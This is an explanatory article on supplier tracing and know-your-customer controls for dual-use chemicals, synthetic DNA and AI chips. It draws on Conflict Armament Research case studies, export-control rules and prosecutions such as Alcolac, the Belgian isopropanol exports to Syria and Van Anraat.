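# Supplier tracing and know-your-customer controls for dual-use chemicals, biological reagents and AI chips

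## What supplier tracing and customer checks are, and how the three kinds of goods are sold

Supplier tracing and know-your-customer (KYC) checks are two ways of keeping ordinary commercial goods out of weapons programmes and other seriously harmful uses. In tracing, investigators start with an item that has turned up in the wrong hands and follow it back through the firms that handled it to find its source and the point where it left lawful possession. A KYC check comes earlier. The seller establishes who a buyer is, who owns it and what it wants the goods for, both when the buyer places an order and for as long as the two do business. Governments and companies apply these methods to industrial chemicals, to biological materials such as synthetic DNA and, more recently, to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

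All of these goods are dual-use, meaning they have ordinary civilian uses but can also be used for weapons or other serious harm. Thiodiglycol is a common solvent in inks and also a precursor (a chemical ingredient) of the blister agent sulphur mustard. Plastics makers use phosgene, which armies released as a weapon in the First World War. Both examples come from *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for the chemical industry that the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office produced before July 2015. Because industry needs such goods, governments mostly control who gets them and leave the trade open.

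These controls are meant to prevent diversion, the passage of a lawfully made or sold item to an unauthorised user or use. Goods can be diverted by theft or by a paying customer who lies about their purpose. In 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used nerve agents and sulphur mustard in its war with Iran. Iraq had bought some of the precursors through legal commercial channels, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023).

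### How tracing and customer checks depend on each other

The most developed definition of tracing comes from the control of small arms. *Small arms tracing*, from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes it as following an illicit weapon from the factory, or from its latest import, along the supply line to the last lawful owner, to establish when and where it became illicit. Tracing is usually described as working backwards, because the investigator starts with an object already in the wrong place and reconstructs its past. The enquiries themselves start with the maker, because the person who last held the object is often unknown or unwilling to talk, and the maker is easier to find. The maker's sales records identify the first buyer, and the investigator then asks that buyer about the next transfer. This continues until somebody cannot, or will not, account for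 where the object went.

Each of these enquiries is a trace request, a formal request to a maker, seller or government to say to whom an identified item was transferred, and when. Together, the answers give the chain of custody, which is the sequence of parties that held the item and the records of each transfer. The investigator must first know exactly which item to ask about, so the Small Arms Survey (2009) makes unique identification the first step of any trace. Gramizzi (2014) points out that tracing weapons from war zones follows the same principles as tracing food, vehicles or any other commodity. These principles also apply to chemicals, DNA and chips, although some of these goods, such as solvents, have no serial numbers.

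A trace therefore depends on records that sellers made years earlier. It stops at a distributor that took cash and kept no invoice. If the distributor recorded the buyer's name, address and stated purpose, which is roughly what a customer check collects, the investigator can go on to look for the buyer. The quality of the check also matters, because a seller that accepted a false name will pass that name on to the investigator.

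The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on dual-use goods, publishes guidance for sellers in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*. Under this guidance, a seller must resolve any red flags, which are signs of possible diversion, before going ahead with a sale. One of the agency's examples is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. If no red flag has come to the seller's notice and no specific rule requires more, the seller may rely on what the customer says and has no duty to verify it. Many records found in a later trace will therefore contain the buyer's own unverified account of itself.

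Tracing can also help sellers check their customers. Conflict Armament Research documents weapons in conflict areas, and its *A Case For Tracing* draws on that fieldwork to argue that tracing the weapons' supply chains can reveal how they were diverted and which trade controls were weak. A seller can use such findings if it receives the names of the parties involved. In March 2024 BIS began sending companies letters that listed foreign parties which, according to commercial trade data, had been diverting high-priority goods to Russia. Names found through physical tracing could be passed on in the same way. The letters asked recipients to scrutinise any transaction with a listed party for red flags, but did not order them to refuse sales.

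### Buyer, consignee and end user

Customer checks are complicated because the firm that orders the goods is often not the one that uses them. US export rules separate the parties for that reason. BIS's licensing rules define the purchaser as the person abroad who made the deal to buy the item. An intermediate consignee, usually a freight forwarder but sometimes a bank, takes possession of the goods as an agent to get them delivered. The ultimate consignee is the principal party abroad that receives the goods. The end user is the person abroad who receives and finally uses them.

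One firm can fill several of these roles. A factory that orders a pump, takes delivery and installs it is the purchaser, ultimate consignee and end user. A forwarding agent cannot be the end user under the BIS definitions. "Intermediary" is the general word for any distributor, reseller, broker or freight agent between the maker and the end user.

Two red flags on the BIS list concern this gap. One is an order that lists a freight forwarding firm as the final destination. The other is an order for goods whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain, such as a request to ship chipmaking equipment to a distributor that has no factory. BIS reasons that such a distributor cannot be the end user, so the seller has to find out who is before it ships. The agency singles out advanced computing items as goods for which a seller would typically have that information.

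### Licences, control lists and the bodies behind them

An export licence is a government's permission to send goods out of the country. Under US law, exports also include the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States (BIS, *§ 734.13 Export*). A re-export is a shipment of goods that are still subject to US rules from one foreign country to another, and it may need its own US licence. Under BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, goods that pass through one country on their way to another count as a re-export to their destination.

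US export rules also cover some goods made abroad. BIS's *What is a reexport?*, a guide for non-US firms, explains that the rules apply to a foreign-made product if more than 25% of its value is controlled US content, or more than 10% if it is going to a country that the United States designates as a supporter of terrorism. For some items, any amount of controlled US content is enough. The rules also cover certain foreign products based on US technology when they are going to particular destinations, which matters a good deal for chips made in Asia.

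Whether a shipment needs a licence depends first on a control list, a government's catalogue of the goods whose export it restricts. The US version, the Commerce Control List, gives each item a classification number and the reasons for control. An exporter checks those reasons against the destination country, then looks at the end user and the end use, which can make a licence necessary even when the item and destination do not. Goods that are not on the list, including widely traded consumer products, can need a licence if the buyer is on a government list of restricted parties or if the seller has reason to know that the buyer is involved in weapons proliferation, so sellers of these goods also need to know who their customers are.

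National lists draw heavily on international agreements:

- The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, requires its member countries to destroy their chemical weapons and to open relevant parts of their chemical industry to declaration and inspection.
- The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements that convention and carries out the inspections.
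- The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons, and has no inspectorate.
- The Australia Group is a voluntary arrangement in which 42 countries and the European Union, by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's count of March 2023, apply common control lists to chemical precursors, pathogens, toxins and related equipment.

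AI chips have no treaty of this kind, and BIS controls them under US law.

### An industrial chemical: producer, distributor, factory

An ink factory might need a few drums of the solvent thiodiglycol a month. The producer makes the solvent in bulk and would rather not handle small accounts, so it sells to a chemical distributor. The distributor stores the solvent, may repack it into smaller containers, and delivers it to the factory along with the other chemicals the factory buys.

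The producer sells to the distributor, a regular customer with a credit history, and learns the factory's name only if it asks or the contract requires it. The haulier is given a delivery address. The distributor's staff deal with the end user. They take its orders, know the usual quantities and may have walked around the site. They would notice a sudden tripling of the order long before the producer did, because the producer's sales to the distributor combine the needs of many customers.

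The state may also get information directly from the factory. The Chemical Weapons Convention groups its listed chemicals into three schedules according to how widely industry uses them, and thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2, for chemicals with some industrial use. In the system that the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office described, a plant that produces, processes or consumes more than one tonne a year of such a precursor needs a permit, and a smaller user reports once a year. Making ink from thiodiglycol would count as processing, but packaging and distribution expressly do not, so under this scheme the authority gets information directly from the producer and the factory but learns much less about the distributor between them.

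If the order crosses a border, the paperwork identifies more of the parties. An Australian export permission covers specified quantities for an approved consignee at a particular destination. If that consignee is a distributor's warehouse, the permission does not identify the factory that will use the goods. Some governments therefore ask for an end-user certificate, in which the recipient states what the goods are for and promises not to pass them on without permission. In the version described in the Australian guide, called an end-user declaration, the signatory promises that the chemicals will not be used for any purpose banned by the convention or sent on to a third country.

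### A synthetic gene: web order to laboratory

Genes are made to order. A biologist pastes the DNA sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, into a form on a supplier's website and adds a delivery address and a purchase order number. The supplier's software works out whether the sequence can be built and at what price. Many suppliers also compare it at this stage with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The supplier then assembles the gene from short, chemically made strands, checks it, and sends it by courier in a small tube.

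The customer provides the design, so the supplier knows the exact sequence it is selling. It usually knows a fair amount about the customer too, because the supply chain is short. The account is in the name of a person at a university or company, and the parcel goes to that institution. But the supplier doesn't see who uses the product in the laboratory. A purchasing office may have ordered it for the whole department, a storeroom may sign for it, and the head of the laboratory knows which student uses it. The firms that sell the supplier its chemical building blocks know who the supplier is, but not who its customers are or which genes it makes.

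Some genes are sold through intermediaries. A local distributor may take orders in a country where the supplier has no office, or a contract research firm may order genes for a client. In both cases the supplier still reads the full sequence, but the account is in the intermediary's name, and the intermediary, rather than the supplier, knows the end user.

### An AI server: designer, server maker, distributor, reseller, data centre

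The chain for AI hardware is the longest of the three. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, relies on other companies to make them. NVIDIA's *Annual Review* (2026) names the companies for its new US production line, with TSMC manufacturing the chips, Amkor and SPIL packaging them (mounting the finished chip so it can connect to a circuit board), and Foxconn and Wistron assembling the complete machines. These firms handle the chips before any sale to a user, and they mainly see the designer's order.

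The chips are then sold directly or through other companies. *Business*, a section of NVIDIA's annual filing, lists equipment makers, system integrators (firms that assemble complete installations) and distributors among the company's direct customers. *Segment Information*, in NVIDIA's accounts, distinguishes direct customers from indirect ones, who buy through a direct customer, and includes cloud providers and AI model makers in both groups. When a large cloud company buys directly, NVIDIA knows the end user of its chips as well as any seller could.

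When a smaller data centre places an ordinary order, the chips may instead pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they arrive (Tavenner, 2026). The designer sells the chips to the manufacturer, which installs them and sells the finished server to the distributor. The distributor sells it to the reseller, which sells it to the data centre. Each firm knows for certain who its own customer is, but relies on what others tell it about the next buyer. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes this chain in Tavenner's interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, and regards each transaction in it as an opportunity for smuggling.

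NVIDIA's accounts show that the buyer and the end user can be in different countries. The company reports revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters and warns that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, it received $42.3 billion in revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan. It estimates that 76% of the data-centre part of that revenue was attributable to end customers based in the United States and Europe. The chip designer therefore has some idea of where its products go, though its published figure for these indirect sales is an estimate.

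According to Tavenner's interview, BIS monitors the supply chain from outside, using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures of violations, and checks on end users abroad. It learns of the parties named in a licence application before the goods move. Feldgoise notes that most AI chips sold abroad are designed by US companies but not made in US factories, which makes it much harder for US law enforcement to detect a diversion or intervene.

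The operator of a data centre is the end user of its servers in the export-control sense, because it receives the machines and runs them. But many operators rent out computing power, so the person who decides what the chips compute may be a customer in another country who never takes possession of any hardware. Only the operator can check who that customer is.

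## Tracing a marked item back through its sellers

Conflict Armament Research (CAR) publishes its tracing procedure, its response figures and many individual cases, including those in which the trail ran out.

### From a captured item to a trace request

CAR's teams examine items that state forces have recovered, that fighters have surrendered or hidden, or that insurgents still hold. They photograph each item and record the date and coordinates. In sensitive places, CAR relies on local data collectors it has trained. It makes little use of social media photographs because their origin is often hard to verify.

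The investigators' next step depends on how the item is marked. A serial number identifies one object, such as a rifle or a phone. A lot or batch number covers everything a factory made in one run, which may be hundreds of drums or many thousands of cartridges. Gramizzi (2014), in *Weapons Tracing in Conflict Theatres*, notes that two rounds from the same lot usually have identical stamps and that the complete codes tend to appear only on the packaging, so a full crate is more useful to an investigator than a loose cartridge. Police laboratories can recover some serial numbers that traffickers have filed off, but goods that never had a mark need chemical or biological methods.

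Marks can also be false. About 2% of the weapons CAR traces are counterfeit, and the share is much higher in West Africa and Afghanistan. When CAR asked the Turkish manufacturer Girsan about two pistols with its name on them, the company recognised one and said the other was an unlicensed copy, which its sales records could not help trace.

Before CAR contacts anyone outside the organization, its analysts review the case with the field investigators and look for inconsistencies. CAR formally traces only some of the items it documents, because others are untraceable and it wants to avoid overwhelming governments and manufacturers with requests about individual objects.

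The trace request goes to the manufacturer or to a government in the chain of custody. Damien Spleeters of CAR described the process for manufacturers at a briefing reported by the trade newsletter WTTL. CAR sends the company all its photographs, the markings and the circumstances of the find, and allows 28 days for an answer. They agree on how CAR may use the information. CAR then summarizes the company's answer and gives the company another 28 days to comment on the summary or correct it, which CAR calls the right of reply. Some manufacturers let CAR follow up with their distributors on condition that it does not name them publicly.

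Conflict Armament Research (CAR) sends trace requests to governments through their missions to the United Nations in New York. CAR says governments have 28 days to object before it publishes, and an objection can send the case back to earlier stages. After publication, anyone involved can still contest the findings, and CAR may withdraw the case from public view until it has settled the dispute.

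If the reply names the next holder, CAR sends that firm a request in turn.

### Why so many traces stop early

CAR is an NGO and has no power to make anyone reply. Police can obtain a court order for a dealer's records in their own country, but they need another state's help to get records held abroad. The main agreement on the subject, the International Tracing Instrument of 2005, is a legally non-binding political commitment among states to help one another trace small arms. Gramizzi points out that it neither requires nor forbids states to answer requests from non-state bodies. CAR also rules out undercover work, so it learns from companies only what they choose to disclose.

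Companies have reason to cooperate because they learn where their products end up and whether someone is copying them. Some have then restricted sales to certain regions.

Between 2015 and 2019, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) sent 3,087 trace requests and received 1,238 formal responses (40%). Of the requests, 1,933 went to governments, whose willingness to answer varied widely by region. Seven European states each answered more than 95% of the time. In 30% of attempted traces, CAR could not get the records because the holder had destroyed or discarded them, said they had expired, or no longer existed as a state or company.

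CAR sorts the replies by how much information they contain. "Expansive" replies contain everything it asked for or more, "permissive" ones contain enough to continue the trace, and "dissuasive" ones contain nothing that would allow further investigation. Most were permissive. CAR adds that "a quarter of those responses (26%)" led to requests further along the supply chain. "Those responses" seems to refer to the permissive replies, but it could mean all 1,238. If it means all of them, about 320 replies led to a further request, or roughly one for every ten requests that CAR had sent.

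Missing answers matter more as the chain gets longer. Suppose, as an illustration and not a CAR finding, that a trace needs answers from three firms in a row and that each firm answers independently. With a 40% response rate, about 6% of traces would be complete (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064). With a 95% rate, about 86% would be. Real answers are unlikely to be independent, since firms in one country face the same laws and officials. The last firm in the chain may well be the least likely to answer, because a trader who sold to a smuggler has more reason to keep quiet than the manufacturer does.

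One of two ways to get around a broken chain is to trace many items at once. If a hundred components had all passed through the same distributor and forty of their makers replied, CAR would have forty separate traces pointing to that distributor, even though the other sixty had failed at the first step.

The other is to compare the items themselves. CAR enters its finds in iTrace, a database built on software that police forces use to compare bombs. *Tracking the illicit traffic in weapons* (Lewis, 2016) explains that investigators can search it for weapons with similar features, neighbouring serial numbers, the same batch or a similar history. CAR used it to match portable anti-aircraft missiles seized as far apart as Lebanon and Mali to batches that its investigators had seen at one depot in southern Libya. The match identified a likely point of diversion without a reply from the original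 exporter, but it did not show who had taken the missiles or how they had travelled.

The 40% figure is now several years old. CAR's later publications, such as the sixth *Diversion Digest* (2026), on armed groups' drones, focus on particular threats and cases. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), written jointly with CAR, counts more than 1,500 requests to manufacturers between February 2022 and April 2025 but gives no response rate, so it is hard to tell whether companies have become more willing to answer since the invasion.

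### The components of Islamic State's bombs

From July 2014 to February 2016, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) examined more than 700 components that Iraqi, Kurdish and Syrian forces had captured from Islamic State, which was making improvised bombs on a nearly industrial scale. Most were ordinary commercial goods that needed no export licence. CAR reported in *Tracing the Supply of Components Used in Islamic State IEDs* (2016) that 51 companies in 20 countries had produced, sold or received the components. It found no evidence that any of these companies had supplied Islamic State directly.

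One of the most complete traces concerned a drum of hydrogen peroxide solution, which food companies use to sterilise cartons. Iraqi police found the drum in Tikrit, refilled with explosive. The Dutch government identified the original buyer. The Sealed Air group, responding on behalf of its Turkish affiliate Diversey Kimya, provided most of the other information in the trace.

| Date in 2014 | Transfer | Drums |
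|---|---|---|
| 20–23 February | Solvay's Dutch plant ships to Diversey Kimya in Turkey, through Antwerp | 180 |
| 19 March | Diversey Gulf, which had agreed to buy the drums from Diversey Kimya, resells them to Serrieh Trading in Erbil, Iraq | 180 |
| 26 March to 8 September | Serrieh Trading sells to the Karwanchi Group in Kirkuk, in four consignments | 160 |
| 7 May | Serrieh Trading sells to Al Safi Danone in Erbil | 20 |

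These sales account for all 180 drums, one of which turned up in Tikrit the following spring. Neither of the two Iraqi end users answered CAR, so the trace ended with two possible sources. The Karwanchi Group had bought eight of every nine drums, but that is weak evidence that the Tikrit drum was one of them. Islamic State could have stolen it from either company or obtained it in some other way.

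CAR had better identification for ten Nokia phones, a model that the group used in remote-controlled bombs, but could not trace them as far. Microsoft, which had bought Nokia's phone business, told CAR which batches the phones belonged to and who had bought and received them. Eight had gone to intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates and two to distributors in Erbil. One phone reached a Dubai freight company on 14 November 2014, and Kurdish forces seized it in Erbil in early December. CAR wrote to the nine trading and freight companies involved to ask about later buyers, but none had replied by the time it published.

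Other traces failed at the maker. The Japanese firm NEC Tokin had a list of every customer for the signal relays that CAR found in the bombs, but said its contracts barred it from naming them. The Turkish cable maker Hes Kablo confirmed it had exported about $70 million of wire to Iraq between 2012 and 2015, far too much to identify the consignment that had included one spool. An Indian explosives manufacturer told CAR it had sold six million metres of detonating cord to a Syrian state-linked factory in 2009 and 2010. CAR had found a spool of the manufacturer's cord in Kobane, but without a lot number or production date it could not say whether the spool came from that sale.

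CAR traced several drums of aluminium paste from a captured bomb workshop to producers in Brazil, Romania and China, and then to three importers in Istanbul. Gültaş Kimya said that it sold only within Turkey, had no control over resale, and knew of no law requiring its customers to sign an end-user agreement. Metkim said that it did not know which client had bought the lot. Marikem said that outside Turkey it exported only to Azerbaijan. The Romanian producer's records showed a shipment of 792 drums to Marikem on 10 October 2014, and Islamic State was using paste from that producer five or six months later.

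CAR concluded that the small traders who bought from the regional distributors appeared to be the weakest link. This fits the evidence, since most of the better-documented chains stop at or just before such traders. But that evidence is mainly a lack of replies at that point, and a trader who ignores a letter may be careless, frightened or guilty.

The tracing had some effect. In June 2016, after two car bombings and a report by Conflict Armament Research (CAR), Turkey's agriculture ministry suspended national sales of the nitrate-based fertiliser that the group had been using, CAR records. CAR then spent 18 months investigating the people and finances behind the purchases. Its *Procurement Networks Behind Islamic State Improvised Weapon Programmes* lists 2015 purchases of one fertiliser in the Turkish province of Şanlıurfa by buyer and weight, details that the first round of requests had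 failed to obtain. The group's agents had bought under false names and through front companies and other people. CAR found that suppliers and governments had overlooked warning signs in these sales, Lauras (2020) reported for AFP in *IS built up arsenal after 'red flags' ignored*.

### Western electronics in weapons used in Ukraine

CAR had worked in Ukraine since 2018, and after the invasion of February 2022 it began taking apart the remains of missiles and drones. By April 2025 it had documented more than 12,000 components from weapons made in Russia, Iran and North Korea. The components carried the marks of about 300 manufacturers, 56 of them based in the United States. US-owned brands accounted for a third of the components in the Russian weapons and 48% of those in the Iranian drones and North Korean missiles, according to Hayes. These shares are based only on components that survived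 the explosions and reached CAR's investigators, so they may differ from the shares in whole weapons.

A brand on a chip is weak evidence of the route the chip took. Many semiconductor companies, including NVIDIA, leave manufacturing to firms in other countries. Brand owners confirmed to CAR that some of the components were counterfeit. A genuine part may have changed hands several times. Hayes reports no evidence that any of the manufacturers exported missile or drone components directly to Russia after the invasion, or to Iran or North Korea, or knew before a sale what the parts were for.

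Investigators can also use production dates printed on components to estimate when a weapon was built. In April 2023 Conflict Armament Research (CAR) found, in an Iranian Shahed 136 drone, a voltage converter that a Chinese company had made that January. The part had been bought, built into the drone and delivered to the front within about three months. CAR's *Dating newly produced Russian missiles used in Kyiv attacks* (2022) concludes that Russia built some of the cruise missiles it fired at Kyiv in November 2022 no more than two months before firing them. Neither the drone nor those missiles could have come entirely from stocks that predated the sanctions.

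Dates can also reveal when a manufacturer replaces foreign parts with domestic ones. In a Russian Kh-69 cruise missile recovered in August 2024, 29% of the components dated 2021 were Russian, compared with 90% of those dated 2023 and 94% of those dated 2024. The missile's makers had evidently turned to domestic parts for their newer supplies, though they still used older foreign ones. This evidence comes from one missile, and the drones are very different. CAR identified the brands of more than 1,400 components in 20 drones of the Shahed 136 pattern, and all but 15 of those components were foreign.

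Component makers face problems that phone and rifle makers do not. In January 2025 CAR traced a signal relay from a North Korean missile to a company in the European Union. The company said it mass-produced the relays without serial numbers, sold them through several distributors for many civilian uses, and could not follow later sales, some of which were online. Manufacturers and governments often told CAR that components had not been subject to export controls when sold.

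Even so, CAR's enquiries into hundreds of supply chains, for parts from different makers, led to a handful of large distributors. That finding depends more on many partial chains than on any single complete one, and it suggests that authorities could disrupt several supply routes by concentrating on a few firms. Hayes adds that most intermediaries in CAR's investigations were local distributors and online retailers trading for profit, with no direct link to the governments they ended up supplying.

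Investigators have traced some routes in detail. CAR found a Japanese component in a Shahed drone in Ukraine in 2023 and, with the manufacturer's help, traced it to a batch sent to a Hong Kong company in 2017. The paperwork listed an electronics firm in China as the end user. UN experts had already seen the same model of component in drones that attacked Saudi Arabia in 2019.

In 2024 CAR traced two types of component from North Korean missiles to one European company. The company had legally sold them to a Hong Kong distributor, shipping them in December 2017 and April 2021. The next reported customers were three wholesalers in China. One had taken part in trade shows on the North Korean border since at least 2009. Another was a customer for the components that CAR found in March 2024 and again in September. The traces identified the last known holders but did not establish who then passed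 the parts to North Korea.

Hong Kong appears often in these cases partly because companies are easy to set up there. The owners need no physical office, and the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately controls the firm, can live elsewhere. CAR saw no sign that the Chinese or Hong Kong authorities knew of or took part in the transactions.

Ukraine published a more recent count in early August 2026, when its military intelligence agency, HUR, said it had identified 5,816 foreign-made components in 202 Russian weapons systems, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components* (2026). HUR showed diplomats a Jetson Orin, a small NVIDIA computer that it said it had recovered from a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. HUR has a reason to emphasize foreign parts, since Ukraine is at war and wants tighter sanctions, but it also found that five of 43 identified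 components in one missile's flight-information unit were Russian-made, as UK Defence Journal reported. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, quotes an assessment that Iskander missiles from 2025 have fewer European and American parts than those from 2022, and more from Russia and Belarus.

### What customs and shipping records add

When nobody answers a trace request, investigators can search customs declarations from many countries, which commercial data firms sell. These records typically list the sender, the recipient, the date, a tariff code for the type of goods, and their quantity or value.

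CAR used such records to study KB Navis, which makes a satellite-navigation unit found in several Russian missiles. KB Navis's purchases from a European subsidiary stopped immediately after February 2022, and over the same period its trade in navigation equipment and microelectronics with a company in China grew sharply. JSC Morion, whose oscillators CAR found in Russian missiles and drones, kept importing components after the United States sanctioned it in October 2024 and the EU did so in February 2025. The goods came from Europe, North America and Asia through a company in China that was under US but not EU sanctions at the time of Hayes's report.

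Trade data can also indicate the overall scale. TechRadar describes an investigation that found nearly 800,000 shipments of restricted goods to Russia between 2022 and 2024, worth close to $4 billion, or about $5,000 each. That average helps explain why, as Hayes observes, thorough checks are unattractive to companies selling small quantities of cheap components to many buyers.

A tariff code covers a broad class of goods, so these records may show that KB Navis imported microelectronics from a certain firm, but not that a chip in a missile came from that delivery. In the Morion case, anyone who looked only at the last leg of the route would see imports from China and might miss the European and North American suppliers. A fall in Russia's recorded imports from Europe can therefore mean that European goods are taking a longer route.

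The recipient on a shipping document may only be a warehouse or freight forwarder. In the Islamic State case, the Romanian aluminium paste went to a Turkish logistics company acting for the importer, and a Dubai freight firm took delivery of one of the phones. The declared use can also be false. Conflict Armament Research traced electromagnetic brakes in Turkish missiles to an EU manufacturer whose goods were supposed to go into medical vehicles.

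Official papers need the same scrutiny. On 24 February 2015, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) found Indian detonating cord and detonators in Kobane, Syria, with markings that led to the Lebanese company Maybel. Lebanon sent CAR the company's import documents, which included an economy ministry import approval dated February 2015 and further requests and approvals from June to September 2015, after CAR had photographed the goods. The documents also named a different exporter from the Indian producers. CAR noted discrepancies in the dates and quantities and said it was looking into them. The documents may have related to another consignment, but in any case they did not account for the goods in Kobane. CAR could see that only because it had a dated photograph to compare them with.

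### How long the records last

A trace can also fail because the item has lasted longer than its records were kept. The International Tracing Instrument sets a minimum of 30 years for keeping manufacturing records and 20 years for all others. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international transfers of conventional weapons, requires only 10 years. So does the UN Firearms Protocol, a legally binding agreement against illicit gun-making and trafficking.

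Conflict Armament Research compared these periods with the ages of 2,578 recovered weapons whose manufacture dates it had established. It found that 71% were more than 20 years old and 64% were more than 30. For nearly two-thirds of the weapons, the maker could therefore have discarded the production record without breaching the agreement. The 71% figure is a less exact guide to how many sales records could have been discarded, because the 20-year period for a sale would normally start at the sale. A rifle made 25 years ago and exported 15 years ago should still have an export record, though it might not under a 10-year rule.

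CAR recommends that states and companies keep accessible digital records indefinitely, which would help with rifles that stay in use for decades. The bomb components and electronics were mostly much newer. The European parts in the North Korean missiles had left the manufacturer about three and seven years before CAR found them, and much of the material from Islamic State was less than a year past its last lawful sale. Even the shortest required record-keeping period would have covered those transactions if the same rules had applied to commercial goods. Most of the traces stopped because a lot number matched too many buyers, a seller had not recorded which customer received which lot, or a company would not reply.

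## Tracing chemicals and biological material without serial numbers

The hydrogen peroxide drum from Tikrit still had its maker's markings, but the peroxide was gone. Bulk goods usually become separated from their labelled containers. Distributors pour tanker loads into their own drums or top up tanks that still hold another supplier's delivery. Factories use up solvents or turn them into other substances. When investigators later take a sample from a bomb crater or an envelope, no label connects it to the container it came from.

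Living material is even harder to trace because it grows. Someone can take a drop of bacterial culture and grow more elsewhere, and the original flask will look untouched.

Investigators can trace a substance that has no serial number by checking records of how much of it was moved and where, or by looking for features of the substance that survive mixing and processing.

### Batch and shipping records

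Investigators can trace chemicals in their original packaging by batch number and shipping papers about as well as they can trace ammunition by lot number. Mixing chemicals from different producers weakens this evidence. If a distributor adds four tonnes from one producer to a tank holding six tonnes from another, every drum it then fills from the tank traces back to both producers, and neither producer's batch number identifies the customer who bought the drum.

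Shipping papers can also reveal a diversion in progress. In the late 1980s, US Customs investigated Alcolac, a Baltimore manufacturer of thiodiglycol, the ink solvent and mustard-gas precursor. According to court documents described in JTA's *U.S. firms linked to shipment of lethal chemicals to Mideast*, an Iranian diplomat in Bonn arranged three shipments in 1987 and 1988. The first two, totaling 90 tons, got through.

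The paperwork for the third shipment, to Singapore, looked odd, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Got Water, Not Nerve Gas Ingredient*. Alcolac had only a general licence, which covered Canada and Western Europe but not Singapore. The shipment was also marked "house to house", meaning that the drums would stay in their containers until they reached their final destination. They would get less scrutiny at the port, and somebody could easily send them on. Customs officers replaced the 120 tons of chemical with water and followed the shipment, so they could watch its route instead of reconstructing it years later.

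US prosecutors then announced that Alcolac would plead guilty to knowingly selling the restricted chemical to a foreign country. They also charged a New Jersey man and a Dutch businessman over sales to Iran and Iraq. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probers Charge 2 in Sale of Poison Gas Ingredient* reported that investigators believed more than 500 tons of the chemical had reached Iraq through Jordan.

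Prosecutors can sometimes win a case on paperwork alone, without knowing what became of the goods. Isopropanol, or rubbing alcohol, is used in disinfectants and varnishes but can also be used to make the nerve agent sarin, according to Euronews' *Three Belgian companies summoned in court for chemicals exports to Syria* (2018). The EU added it to the list of substances banned from export to Syria in July 2013. Belgian authorities accused three firms of shipping isopropanol and three other chemicals there without a licence between May 2014 and December 2016, according to WorldECR's *Belgian companies prosecuted for unlicensed chemical exports to Syria* (2018).

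The Belgian weekly *Knack* found that 168 tonnes of isopropanol had gone to Syria and Lebanon, according to The New Arab's *Belgian firms face prosecution over chemical exports Syria*. Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018) gives a figure of 96 tonnes for Syria alone, so the rest presumably went to Lebanon. The firms facing prosecution were a chemical wholesaler, a customs agent and a logistics company, and all of them said they had acted in good faith. The finance ministry said they had left isopropanol off the shipping documents.

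An Antwerp court convicted all three firms in February 2019, as Duane Morris' *Belgium* (2019) reports. The fines totalled more than €900,000, but the court suspended most of that, leaving the firms to pay €200,000 between them. The wholesaler's manager received a suspended four-month sentence, and a manager of the other two firms received a 12-month prison sentence. Because the charges concerned licences and declarations, prosecutors did not have to show that any of the isopropanol had ended up in a weapon.

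Campaign groups later tried the same approach with other shipments to Syria. Belgian and German customs told them that the companies involved had no authorisations, and the groups filed complaints with prosecutors in Antwerp, Hamburg and Essen, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian company targetted in Syrian chemical weapons probe*.

### Stock accounting

Stock accounting can reveal that goods are missing before anyone finds them in the wrong hands. The site works out how much it ought to have left:

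opening stock + receipts − use − sales − known losses = closing stock

Staff then measure what is there, and any difference is material the site cannot account for. But every measurement has some error. The table shows invented figures for one year at an ink factory that resells some of its solvent and measures each quantity with a standard error of 0.5%.

| Item | Tonnes | Standard error (tonnes) |
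|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 40.0 | 0.20 |
| Receipts | 120.0 | 0.60 |
| Use | 110.0 | 0.55 |
| Sales | 20.0 | 0.10 |
| Known losses | 0.5 | negligible |
| Closing stock, calculated | 29.5 | |
| Closing stock, measured | 29.3 | 0.15 |

The factory is short by 0.2 tonnes, roughly one drum. Independent errors partly cancel, so their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares, which here is about 0.86 tonnes. The shortfall is well within that error. If the manager investigated only gaps of more than two standard errors, a thief could take eight drums in a year without prompting an inquiry.

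Adding up the balances over several years makes steady theft easier to detect, but only slowly. If one drum is stolen each year, the missing amount grows in proportion to the number of years and the random error only with its square root, yet the total would still take nearly 70 years to pass two standard errors. A flow meter with a constant bias would be worse, since its error would grow as fast as the theft. Counting sealed drums is far more exact, so the method suits a warehouse better than a plant full of tanks and pipes. Even a clear gap shows only that material went missing at that site during that period, not who took it.

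The Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat bought more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan between 1984 and 1988 and supplied it to Iraq through companies in several countries, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010). His indictment said he had tried to hide the trade behind a Panamanian company based in Switzerland, the Taipei Times (2005) reported.

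The Court of Appeal in The Hague, whose reasoning the European court reproduced, relied on quantities and dates. It found that Van Anraat had made twenty shipments under three letters of credit (banks' promises to pay a seller who presents the right documents) and had supplied at least 38% of the thiodiglycol that Iraq received from 1980 to 1988. All other suppliers had stopped by the end of 1984, and his first shipment arrived towards the summer of 1985. He delivered about 197 tonnes in 1985, and the court thought it very likely that some of it went into munitions that same year.

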